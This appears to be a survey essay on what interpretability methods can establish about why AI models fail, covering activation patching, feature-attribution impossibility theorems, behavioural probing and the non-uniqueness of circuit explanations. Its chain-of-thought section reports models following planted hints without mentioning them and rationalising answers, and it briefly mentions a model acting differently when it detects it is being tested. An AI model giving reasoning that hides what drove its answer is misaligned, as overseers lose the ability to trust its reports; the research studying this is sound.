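# What Interpretability Can and Cannot Establish About Why AI Models Fail

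## What it means to explain a model failure

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what trained models have learned and why they behave as they do. It is needed because of how developers build these models. They choose a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and a training procedure that changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Developers specify this learning process but not the rules that the finished network follows, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

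A model failure is an output, or a pattern of outputs, that is wrong or harmful by a stated standard. Researchers usually can't trace a failure to a faulty line of code, so they turn to other evidence. Behavioural interpretability uses only inputs and outputs. Feature attribution, a common behavioural technique, scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Mechanistic interpretability uses the network's weights and the values it computes between input and output.

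### A wrong date for a treaty

In an invented example, two small states signed the Treaty of Halvern in 1742. A user asks a language model for the year, and the model outputs 1724. Someone who asks why may want to know any of three things, and answering one can leave the other two unanswered.

One question is which internal computation produced the wrong year, meaning which part of the network would have led to a different year if it had been changed. Another is what that computation does. Suppose researchers trace the error to a group of units two-thirds of the way through the network. Those units could be retrieving a wrong date stored during training, supplying a typical eighteenth-century date because none was stored, or suppressing a correct date that earlier units had retrieved. Each case needs a different repair, even though the location is the same. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*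 (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) treats finding location and function as separate steps of reverse engineering. Researchers first break the network into parts, then form a hypothesis about what each part does, then test it.

The internal cause of a failure is the computation inside the trained network that produces it. Finding that cause leaves open the training origin, which is the data or training step without which the network would not have that internal cause. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the same distinction between asking "why did a model do X on Y input" and asking why the model developed the behaviour at all. They grant that the first question is useful for product assurance and legal compliance, but argue that a science of AI needs the second. Their examples include the image generator DALL-E 2, which produced mostly white men for prompts such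 as "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which made the pictures more varied but did not change the bias in the network.

At least three rival origins could lie behind the date 1724:

- A human author swapped two digits on a web page that went into the training data.
- An earlier language model produced the wrong year in an article, someone put the article online, and the newer model's developers collected it with everything else.
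- Every page in the data gives the right year, and the network generalised wrongly. Treaties from that region cluster in the 1720s, Halvern's own date appeared too rarely to leave a trace, and the network outputs a year that fits the pattern.

Faulty text is the obvious suspect. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper of 2026, includes noisy, outdated and contradictory training data among the possible sources of unsupported statements. But correct text can lead to errors too, and here there is a proof. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. Three attempts yielded three different dates, all wrong. Their analysis compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting plausible statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can do the sorting: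 count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the sorting goes wrong often, so must the writing. In symbols,

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, the stage in which a network learns to predict text. One consequence is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in error-free training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

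A model could escape the bound by always outputting "I don't know", since it would then make no errors. But such a model would fit the training text poorly, and later training tends not to favour it either. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune models to score well on them reward guessing. A wrong date can therefore come partly from a training step and not from any document.

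A human typo and an earlier model's error can enter the training data as exactly the same string of characters. If two training sets contain the same text in the same order, and every other detail of training matches, the finished networks are identical. Any failure then has the same internal causes in both, and only records from outside the network could show whether a human or a model made the original error.

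Recursive contamination occurs when a model picks up flaws or traits from training data that earlier models generated. A model may simply copy an error from an earlier model's text. In model collapse, models trained on model outputs over generations lose rare content and accumulate errors. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait. Later sections compare the Treaty of Halvern case with the evidence for each form.

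### How a language model computes, and how researchers intervene

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, a type of network that turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They depend on the prompt, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training.

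Each layer contains two kinds of component. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: for each token it computes how much weight to give to the other tokens available to it, and brings over information in those proportions. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the list at each position separately, and Barez and colleagues associate it with the retrieval of facts. Neither replaces the list it works on. Each adds to it, so that, leaving out some rescaling,

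list after a layer = list before it + attention output + MLP output

and the list at the end of the stack is the initial one plus everything that every component added. From that final list the network computes a probability for each possible next token. In the treaty example, attention heads might bring the name "Halvern" to the position where the year is due, and an MLP might then add a contribution that favours 1724.

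Researchers test such an explanation by changing part of the model's computation and observing the effect. Ablation removes a component or fixes its output at a constant, such as zero or its average value. Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. For example, a researcher might run the model on a question about a different treaty, which the model dates to 1801, save the output of one MLP, and insert that output while the model processes the question about Halvern. If the answer moves from 1724 towards 1801, the MLP carries information that matters for the year. Researchers usually measure the effect by taking a metric, such as the gap between the model's scores for the two years, and subtracting its value after the change from its value before.

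The direction of a patch affects what it shows. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to the method, considers a "clean" prompt that elicits the behaviour and a "corrupt" one that does not. Moving an activation from the corrupt run into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Moving it from the clean run into the corrupt run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a component can pass one test and fail the other.

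A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to produce a given behaviour. The standard small example completes repeated sequences, so given A B C A B, the network should output C. An attention head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a head in a later layer finds that position and copies C forward. Barez and colleagues report that these two heads suffice for this behaviour in a two-layer network without MLPs, and that larger models do it in more complicated ways. Definitions differ on how much a circuit has to reproduce. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires a circuit to fully recreate the model's input-output behaviour on its own. Published circuits usually fall short of this. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically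 accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

Heads and single units are also hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A unit that is active for treaty dates may also be active for cooking times. To find parts that are easier to interpret, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the first network's activations as combinations of features from a much larger set. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once, so each activation is represented by only a few features. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, and they may find one that is active on treaty dates and little else.

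### What counts as a cause

Ablation and patching assume that X is a cause of Y if changing X, with everything else held fixed, changes Y. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes this idea of causation from the philosopher James Woodward. In this view, explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it, which lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A unit may be active whenever the model gets a date wrong without causing the error. If changing the unit's value doesn't change the date, its activity is a symptom of the error.

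"With the rest held fixed" needs some care. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as three equations,

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two layers, and Y is the output. An intervention changes one or more of the equations. Setting a unit in H₂ to zero overrides part of f₂ and leaves f₁, f₃ and the input alone. What stays fixed is the input and the other equations, and not every other value: the network computes Y afresh from the altered H₂, otherwise no effect could ever appear. For a given input and a given intervention the result is fully determined, which makes a neural network an unusually convenient object for causal experiments.

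The test also accepts causes that are not specific enough to be worth reporting. Removing the entire first layer would change the date the model gives for the treaty, and so would deleting the word "Halvern" from the question. Changing a cause worth reporting should alter that date and leave most others the same.

The same definition applies to training origins, but the experiment is much harder. To find out whether the mistyped web page caused the error, one would retrain the network without that page and ask it about Halvern again. Training data attribution estimates how a model would differ if given examples had been left out, usually without retraining. Influence functions, for instance, calculate how the weights and the output would shift if one training example counted slightly more. Researchers again have to decide what to hold fixed. Data used late in training has more influence than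 data used early. Biderman and colleagues therefore separate methods that reshuffle the data and retrain from methods that hold the actual training run fixed and examine how an example affected that particular network. They complain that published work often confuses the two.

### When the evidence fits only one explanation

If we know only that a + b = 10, we cannot determine a, which could be 3, 7, or −40. Measuring the same sum again, however precisely, will not help. A different observation would help. For example, if we also learn that a − b = 4, then a must be 7. We could also restrict the permitted answers by assuming that a and b are equal, which gives a = 5, but that answer is correct only if the assumption is.

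An explanation is identifiable when it is the only one of the permitted kind that fits the available evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after a dead salmon in which a careless brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion, makes identifiability a condition for trusting an interpretability result. In its account, identifiability depends on the network and also on the questions researchers ask about it, the explanations they allow and the way they measure fit.

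The sum resembles a real model because a transformer's final list of numbers is also a sum of contributions. Someone who knew the entire list could not work out from it which component had raised the score for 1724. Recording the activations reveals the separate terms, but more than one account of what those terms do may still fit.

### Four kinds of limit

An attempt to explain the wrong date can fall short because several explanations fit everything the permitted experiments can reveal. As with the sum, repeating those experiments rules none of them out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the honest result is then all the explanations that fit, not just the one a method happened to return.

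Even when an answer is unique, computing it may be impractical. A large network has more combinations of components than anyone could ablate one by one, and retraining it once for every suspect web page would take too much computation. Barez and colleagues describe fine-grained analysis of the largest models as resource-intensive and "sometimes intractable". Faster hardware or a more efficient method can help with some of these problems, but neither would make an ambiguous answer unique.

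The estimate may also be unreliable. Two researchers may identify different parts of the same network if they use different prompts, or the same method with different random starting points. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that sparse autoencoders can learn different features from different random initialisations. The usual remedies are larger samples, repeated runs and reported margins of error.

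The easiest limit to overlook is that researchers may measure something other than what they claim. Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier on a model's activations, and it recovers the correct year, 1742, from the middle layers. The classifier's accuracy measures whether the information is present, but claiming that the model "knew" the right date and overrode it requires an intervention to test whether the network uses that information. Similarly, finding a page in the training data with the wrong date, 1724, doesn't establish whether the model would have given the right year without that page.

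## What behaviour alone can show about a cause

People who want to explain a model failure often can't see inside the model. A company that pays for access to a language model, for instance, may only be able to send it prompts and read the outputs. Those prompts and outputs can establish a good deal about what triggers a failure, but much less about which computation produced it, because different computations can produce the same outputs.

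### Networks that agree and compute differently

Suppose one program computes (a + b)² and another computes a² + 2ab + b². They return the same number for every a and b, so no input will reveal which one is running. Two neural networks that have agreed on every test so far will usually still disagree on some input nobody has tried.

Both are cases of underspecification, in which several explanations fit the same observations equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applied the term to training. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data, which developers take from the same source as the training data but reserve for testing. The paper found that such models could behave very differently once deployed, with examples from medical imaging, language processing and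 genomics. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the degree of underspecification as the number of ways to fit the training data that give different predictions on data from other sources.

Suppose two models both wrongly date the Treaty of Halvern to 1724, one because it stored the wrong date and the other because it stored no date and outputs a typical year for the region. Asking about an obscure treaty that the same two states signed in 1790 might distinguish them, since the second model would probably give a year in the 1720s again. But someone has to think of that question, and a third explanation may fit both answers.

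*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes underspecification from overdetermination, where a single network contains several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. It recommends addressing underspecification by narrowing the range of permitted explanations, and overdetermination by using more targeted interventions.

Two networks can have almost the same accuracy while their activations still differ because of how they were trained. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of networks. The members of each pair had different training histories and then went through the same 10,000 further updates. By the end, their average accuracies were 98.60% and 98.48%, and they disagreed on 2.7% of individual examples. A score for how much of the earlier history remained visible in their activations still averaged 0.153, where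 zero would mean no trace.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can assign very similar probabilities to outputs, as measured by KL divergence, while their internal representations are very dissimilar. If the probabilities are identical, however, and one of the models meets a condition on how varied its representations are, then a reversible linear transformation turns one model's representations into the other's, according to *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026). But no finite set of tests can establish that two models agree exactly on every input. The result also concerns only the final list of numbers from which a model computes its probabilities, and earlier layers could still produce that list in different ways.

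### What a feature attribution leaves open

SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two widely used feature attribution methods, compare a model's output on an input with its output on a baseline of one or more reference inputs. SHAP usually uses the training data as its baseline, while Integrated Gradients usually uses a single input, such as an all-black image.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on every method that has two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients share. Write f for the model, μ for the baseline and Φⱼ for the score of feature j, out of p features. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on x and its average output on the baseline:

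Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φₚ = f(x) − average of f(X), with X drawn from μ

A method is linear if features that don't interact get the scores they would get alone. That is, whenever f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ),

Φⱼ(f, μ, x) = Φ(fⱼ, μⱼ, xⱼ)

where μⱼ is the baseline for feature j alone. Both properties sound like things one would want.

An example with one feature shows the trouble. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the slope of the function on the way. With baseline 0 this comes to

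attribution = x × ∫₀¹ f′(αx) dα = f(x) − f(0)

For f(x) = x, the attribution at x = 1 is 1. A second function, h, rises from 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1 and keeps falling. Its slope is 4 over the first half of the path and −2 over the second, so its attribution is also 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. Yet a small increase in x from 1 raises f and lowers h. If the output were the probability of getting a loan and x were the applicant's savings, an applicant at x = 1 would have the same attribution under both functions, but should save more under f and less under h.

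The reverse also happens. A function that equals x from 0.5 upwards but is −4 at x = 0 gets an attribution of 5, even though it is identical to f near x = 1.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalise the example by treating the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its present value. The null hypothesis specifies one response, say rising, and the alternative specifies another, say falling. A test takes the attribution and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, taken for whichever rising model gives the worst result. Its sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, again for the worst falling model. Someone who ignored the attribution and rejected with a fixed probability τ would have specificity 1 − τ and sensitivity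 τ, which sum to 1. The theorem is that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

It needs two assumptions. First, feature j can vary around its present value, and the baseline puts some weight outside the range being asked about. For SHAP, a single training example outside that range is typically enough. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that follow either response near x and are made of two linear pieces everywhere else. Ordinary neural networks of modest size can represent such functions. The second assumption fails for linear models, which attributions do recover correctly.

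Under these assumptions, for any response near x and any number φ, there is a model that has that response and receives the attribution φ. We can construct it by changing the function away from x until the attribution equals φ. A model that rises near x and one that falls near x can therefore have the same attribution. A test that uses only the attribution rejects with the same probability r for both, so its sensitivity is at most r and its specificity is at most 1 − r.

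This is a worst-case result, so attributions may still be right about most of the networks that training produces. A particular user may well draw the correct conclusion, but can't know that it is correct without further knowledge about the model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on five datasets of tables and three of images, with ten trained networks for each. They tested whether attributions can show if raising a feature raises the output, and if the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the neighbourhood of x, such as the plain slope, did much better on some of the tables but no better on images.

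These failures matter because people act on the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival because their Shapley values, which SHAP computes, were near zero. A score of zero doesn't in general support that conclusion.

The proof covers features that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few possible values. A word that is either present in a prompt or deleted from it has only two, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. There is also little need for an attribution in that case, since one can delete the word and see whether the output changes.

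### Rankings that change with retraining

A separate difficulty arises when features carry much the same information. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a lending model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income. The two are strongly correlated, or collinear, so the model can rely on either. Retraining it from a different random starting point may change which one is more important, and that could change the reason a lender gives for refusing someone credit.

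Their theorem concerns three things one might want from a ranking of features. It is faithful if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model in question gives j the higher importance. It is stable if it stays the same whichever model the training procedure happens to return. And it is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP. Caraker and colleagues also describe the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

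Suppose that, of two equally good models, f gives income more importance than the debt ratio and f′ does the opposite. A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other. If it puts income higher, stability requires the same order for both models, but faithfulness to f′ requires the opposite order. If it puts the debt ratio higher, the same conflict arises with f, so no ranking can have all three properties.

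The argument depends on such models existing, and the evidence that they do is good. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, and on a standard breast cancer dataset some pairs of features swapped places 48% of the time. Their formulas for how unequal the importances become are much rougher. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, the idealised theory for boosted decision trees predicts that the favoured feature gets 5.26 times the importance of the other, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

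Feature rankings can be made more stable by allowing some pairs of features to tie. Caraker and colleagues train many models from different random seeds and average each feature's importance across them. Interchangeable features then tie in expectation, and with 25 or more models, rankings flip less than 1% of the time.

This is a sensible way to find out which features a training procedure tends to rely on. It doesn't help much with a failure in one deployed model, because an average over 25 models doesn't describe any particular one. The theorem doesn't rule out a ranking that is faithful to a single model, but that ranking won't carry over to the next model. Retraining 25 times is also far more practical for a lending model than for a large language model.

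### Querying the model many times

If the question is whether an output depends on some feature, the obvious thing is to change the feature and look. Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a procedure with a guarantee. Suppose that the output can't change faster than L for each unit of the feature, and that we want to know whether it moves by at least ε anywhere within a range δ. Draw n values at random from that range, run the model on each, and conclude that the feature matters if the output moves. When the feature does nothing, this never gives a false alarm. When it does matter, the probability of detecting it is, in the worst case,

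1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

This is because the output can't jump. If it has moved by ε at one value, it must also have moved somewhat at nearby values, and random draws will eventually land among them. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for a detection rate just over 90%.

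Repeated querying can succeed here where SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail because every query addresses the question being asked. A complete attribution must also account for how the function behaves far from the input, near the baseline. However, repeated querying requires someone to state the question precisely first.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its system, CHIVE, collects 30 responses from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate AI judge checks how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

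In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function with two parameters named "max" and "min". The call randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. It returned when the agent used other names that suggested a range. This is strong evidence that the names triggered the error.

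Behavioural evidence of this kind is not evidence about the internal cause, and Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that it is. They define an explanation as a claim about behaviour, and expressly not about the computation inside the model or the data that led to the behaviour. In another of their cases, a model asked to convert code to MATLAB replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It did the same with other MATLAB prompts but never with R or JavaScript. Its training data may have been full of MATLAB tutorials that plot sine waves, but no edit to the prompt could confirm that.

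Karvonen and colleagues gave AI predictors a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved predictions over the transcript alone. The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. The experiment only tested reading activations. It excluded activation patching, which changes them, because patching would have come close to running the edit itself.

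The test also favours behavioural evidence, because every case had a cause that a change to the prompt could isolate, and Karvonen and colleagues filtered out behaviour that shifted with trivial rewording. Other suspected causes may be impossible to isolate cleanly by editing the prompt. Their example is a model that behaves differently because it has detected that it is being tested, but does not mention this in its output.

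A researcher could rename the Treaty of Halvern, move it to another region, or ask the model about a treaty that never existed. If the model gives dates in the 1720s for invented treaties from the treaty's original region but not from elsewhere, it probably applies a regional pattern. If it gives 1724 only when the name "Halvern" appears, a stored date is more likely. Either result narrows the possible causes but does not identify the units involved.

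### What models write about their own reasoning

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this text faithful when it reflects what determined the answer. A faithful chain of thought would make the answer much easier to explain.

The basic tests date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues planted hints in prompts and found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it, as *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) cut models' written reasoning short or inserted errors into it, on the principle that a model which gives the same answer regardless isn't relying on that reasoning. Models that broke a question into smaller ones changed their answers much more often than models using an ordinary chain of thought. *Measuring Faithfulness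 in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) also paraphrased the reasoning to test whether the exact wording carried hidden information, and found little sign that it did.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the hint experiment to 12 openly available reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, another cited an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, and another cited an answer key obtained without authorisation. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the answer suggested by a text hint. A second model then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint as a reason. It did in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 79.4% for the unauthorised answer key but only 35.5% for the supposed earlier answer. Model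 size was a poor predictor of the rate. Young ran each question without a hint only once, so a few of the switches may have happened by chance.

These percentages, like any single faithfulness rate, mean little unless one knows what the scorer counted as acknowledgement. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale phrases gave 74.4%, the same search backed by a panel of three models gave 82.6%, and the single judge gave 69.7%. For hints from the professor, the panel method gave 97.3% and the judge gave 53.9%. Nearly all the disagreement came from chains of thought that mentioned the professor but, in the judge's view, did not rely on the professor's opinion. The choice of method also changed the models' rankings, and Qwen3.5-27B fell from first place to seventh.

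*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) questions whether the test measures faithfulness. It argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since it may still describe steps that the answer depended on.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models without using hints. The models answered 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first, so exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered no. When asked the reverse, it often answered no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful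 only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, both now old models.

Arcuschin and colleagues read this as rationalisation, in which the model settles on an answer and then produces arguments for it. They grant that rewording a question may instead change which facts the model retrieves, and that those facts then determine the answer. They could partly predict the model's leaning from activations recorded before the reasoning began, which supports their reading. But information can be present in a network without being used, so this result doesn't establish which explanation is right. They treat consistent behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for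 a faithful account of the internal computation.

A more favourable picture comes from asking whether explanations are useful. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed that a good explanation should let an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models this way on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, for instance two heart patients who differ only in age. Other models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation given for the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

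(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, the score would be one third. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In a dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

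Studies disagree on whether a model has better access to its own workings than an outsider has. Mayne and colleagues think it does, because a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful than those written by other models, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two small models to predict how prompt edits would affect themselves and each other, and each model's behaviour was predicted as well by the other model as by itself. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the question is still open. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) tested whether models could edit an input so that their own answer would change. They did this easily with large edits but were unreliable when the edit had to be small, which is when an explanation would be informative.

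Training can make chains of thought more faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% by copying them. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, changes to the training procedure made the answers depend more on the written reasoning and less directly on the prompt.

Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought would not show whether a person or an earlier model first got the treaty's date wrong, because identical networks given the same prompt and the same random choices also produce identical explanations.

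## Whether a mechanistic explanation is unique

Researchers can record and change every activation behind a model's wrong date for the Treaty of Halvern, so they can answer some questions that they couldn't answer from its behaviour alone. But more than one explanation of those activations may still pass every test.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check candidate explanations one by one, which is far from feasible for a language model. They called two explanations incompatible if both addressed the same behaviour and met the same standard, but proposed different algorithms or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Two descriptions of one mechanism at different levels of detail would not count as incompatible.

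### Two ways to look for a mechanism

Researchers can start with a circuit and then interpret it. They measure how far the circuit falls short of reproducing the full network's behaviour:

circuit error = share of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs

A circuit with zero error still needs an interpretation, which assigns a meaning to each neuron. Méloux and colleagues require these meanings to be consistent. Suppose two neurons stand for "the first input is 1" and "the second input is 1", and a later neuron stands for "both inputs are 1". The later neuron must be in its "yes" state exactly when both earlier ones are.

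Alternatively, researchers can start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For the treaty, the algorithm might be "find the region, then give a typical year for that region". They guess which activations hold the region and replace their values with the ones they take on a question about a treaty from another region. This method, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with a stricter test. The network's answer has to change to the year that the algorithm gives when researchers make the same swap of regions in it.

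Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that pass:

IIA = (pairs of inputs on which network and algorithm agree after the swap) / (all pairs of inputs)

For example, the function XOR takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for it computes P, "at least one input is 1", and Q, "both inputs are 1", and returns 1 if P is true and Q is false. XOR normally returns 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1). But if we run the algorithm on (0, 0) and replace P with its value from (1, 1), P is true and Q is still false, so the algorithm returns 1. A network that implements this algorithm in the neurons under test must also return 1 after the corresponding swap. Each of the four possible inputs can receive the value of P from any of the four, which makes 16 combinations. If the network agreed with the algorithm on 12 of them, its interchange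 intervention accuracy (IIA) for P would be 0.75. For larger models, researchers estimate the score from a random sample of combinations.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for XOR

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit as if it were a complete network, and 85 had zero error. Then they went through each of these circuits layer by layer, listing every logic gate (such as AND or OR) that each neuron could stand for. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

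Starting from algorithms did not produce a unique explanation. The search covered only two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate steps. It found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm, even though the count excluded any mapping that a more extensive one already covered.

These explanations can differ in what they say each neuron computes. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in a similar network. When both inputs are 0, the activation of one second-layer neuron lies between its levels for two 1s and for a single 1. Reading the neuron as a logic gate requires choosing a cut-off between "no" and "yes". Depending on which side of the middle level the cut-off falls, the neuron detects either that both inputs are 1 or that exactly one is, in which case it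 has already computed XOR. The other neuron in the layer has the same ambiguity, and the interpretations differ on which of the two performs the decisive step. All 24 match every activation in the circuit.

Other disagreements are less important. Some of the 24 interpretations differ only in whether a neuron computes OR or copies one of its inputs, and these two functions give different outputs only for a combination of earlier values that never occurs. Adding one idle connection to a circuit also produces what counts as a second circuit. The total of 45,543 therefore overstates the number of meaningfully different explanations, but a single disagreement over which neuron computes XOR is enough to show that the explanation is not unique.

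The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on a single logic gate, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. These counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that left out less than 30% of the network.

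In networks with three neurons in each layer, the number of explanations for each gate fell as the networks learned more gates at once, up to about four gates, with no clear trend beyond that. Presumably, sharing a few neurons among several tasks leaves less room for alternative explanations. Adding noise to the training inputs left fewer circuits but more interpretations overall.

The ambiguity also persists with realistic images. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using images from the standard MNIST dataset. It had two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons and a single output. Enumerating the circuits of the whole network was infeasible, so they cut it at the first of the three-neuron layers and searched the small part after the cut, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part could continue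 into any of these, so the full network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. However, the part they searched was barely larger than the XOR network.

### Why any algorithm can be made to fit

In the XOR search, each step of an algorithm had its own neurons. But trained networks tend to spread one piece of information over many neurons, so researchers looking for an algorithm usually transform the activations first. They do this with an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's list of activations into another list of the same length. They assign entries of the new list to the algorithm's variables, perform the swap there, and convert the result back into activations. If interventions on the network then have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

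Most researchers use linear maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without that restriction. They proved that any algorithm that solves a task is then a perfect causal abstraction of any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs one after another, as with finite texts or digital images.
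- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, and for every possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network produce that output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network gives the right output on every input.

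The proof constructs a suitable map one layer at a time. Because the inputs can be listed, so can the activations they produce in a given layer. There are far more real numbers than items on any such list, so the map can give every activation pattern its own code number and put a code for the whole pattern in each entry of its output. A single entry is then enough to work out the value of any variable in the algorithm up to that point.

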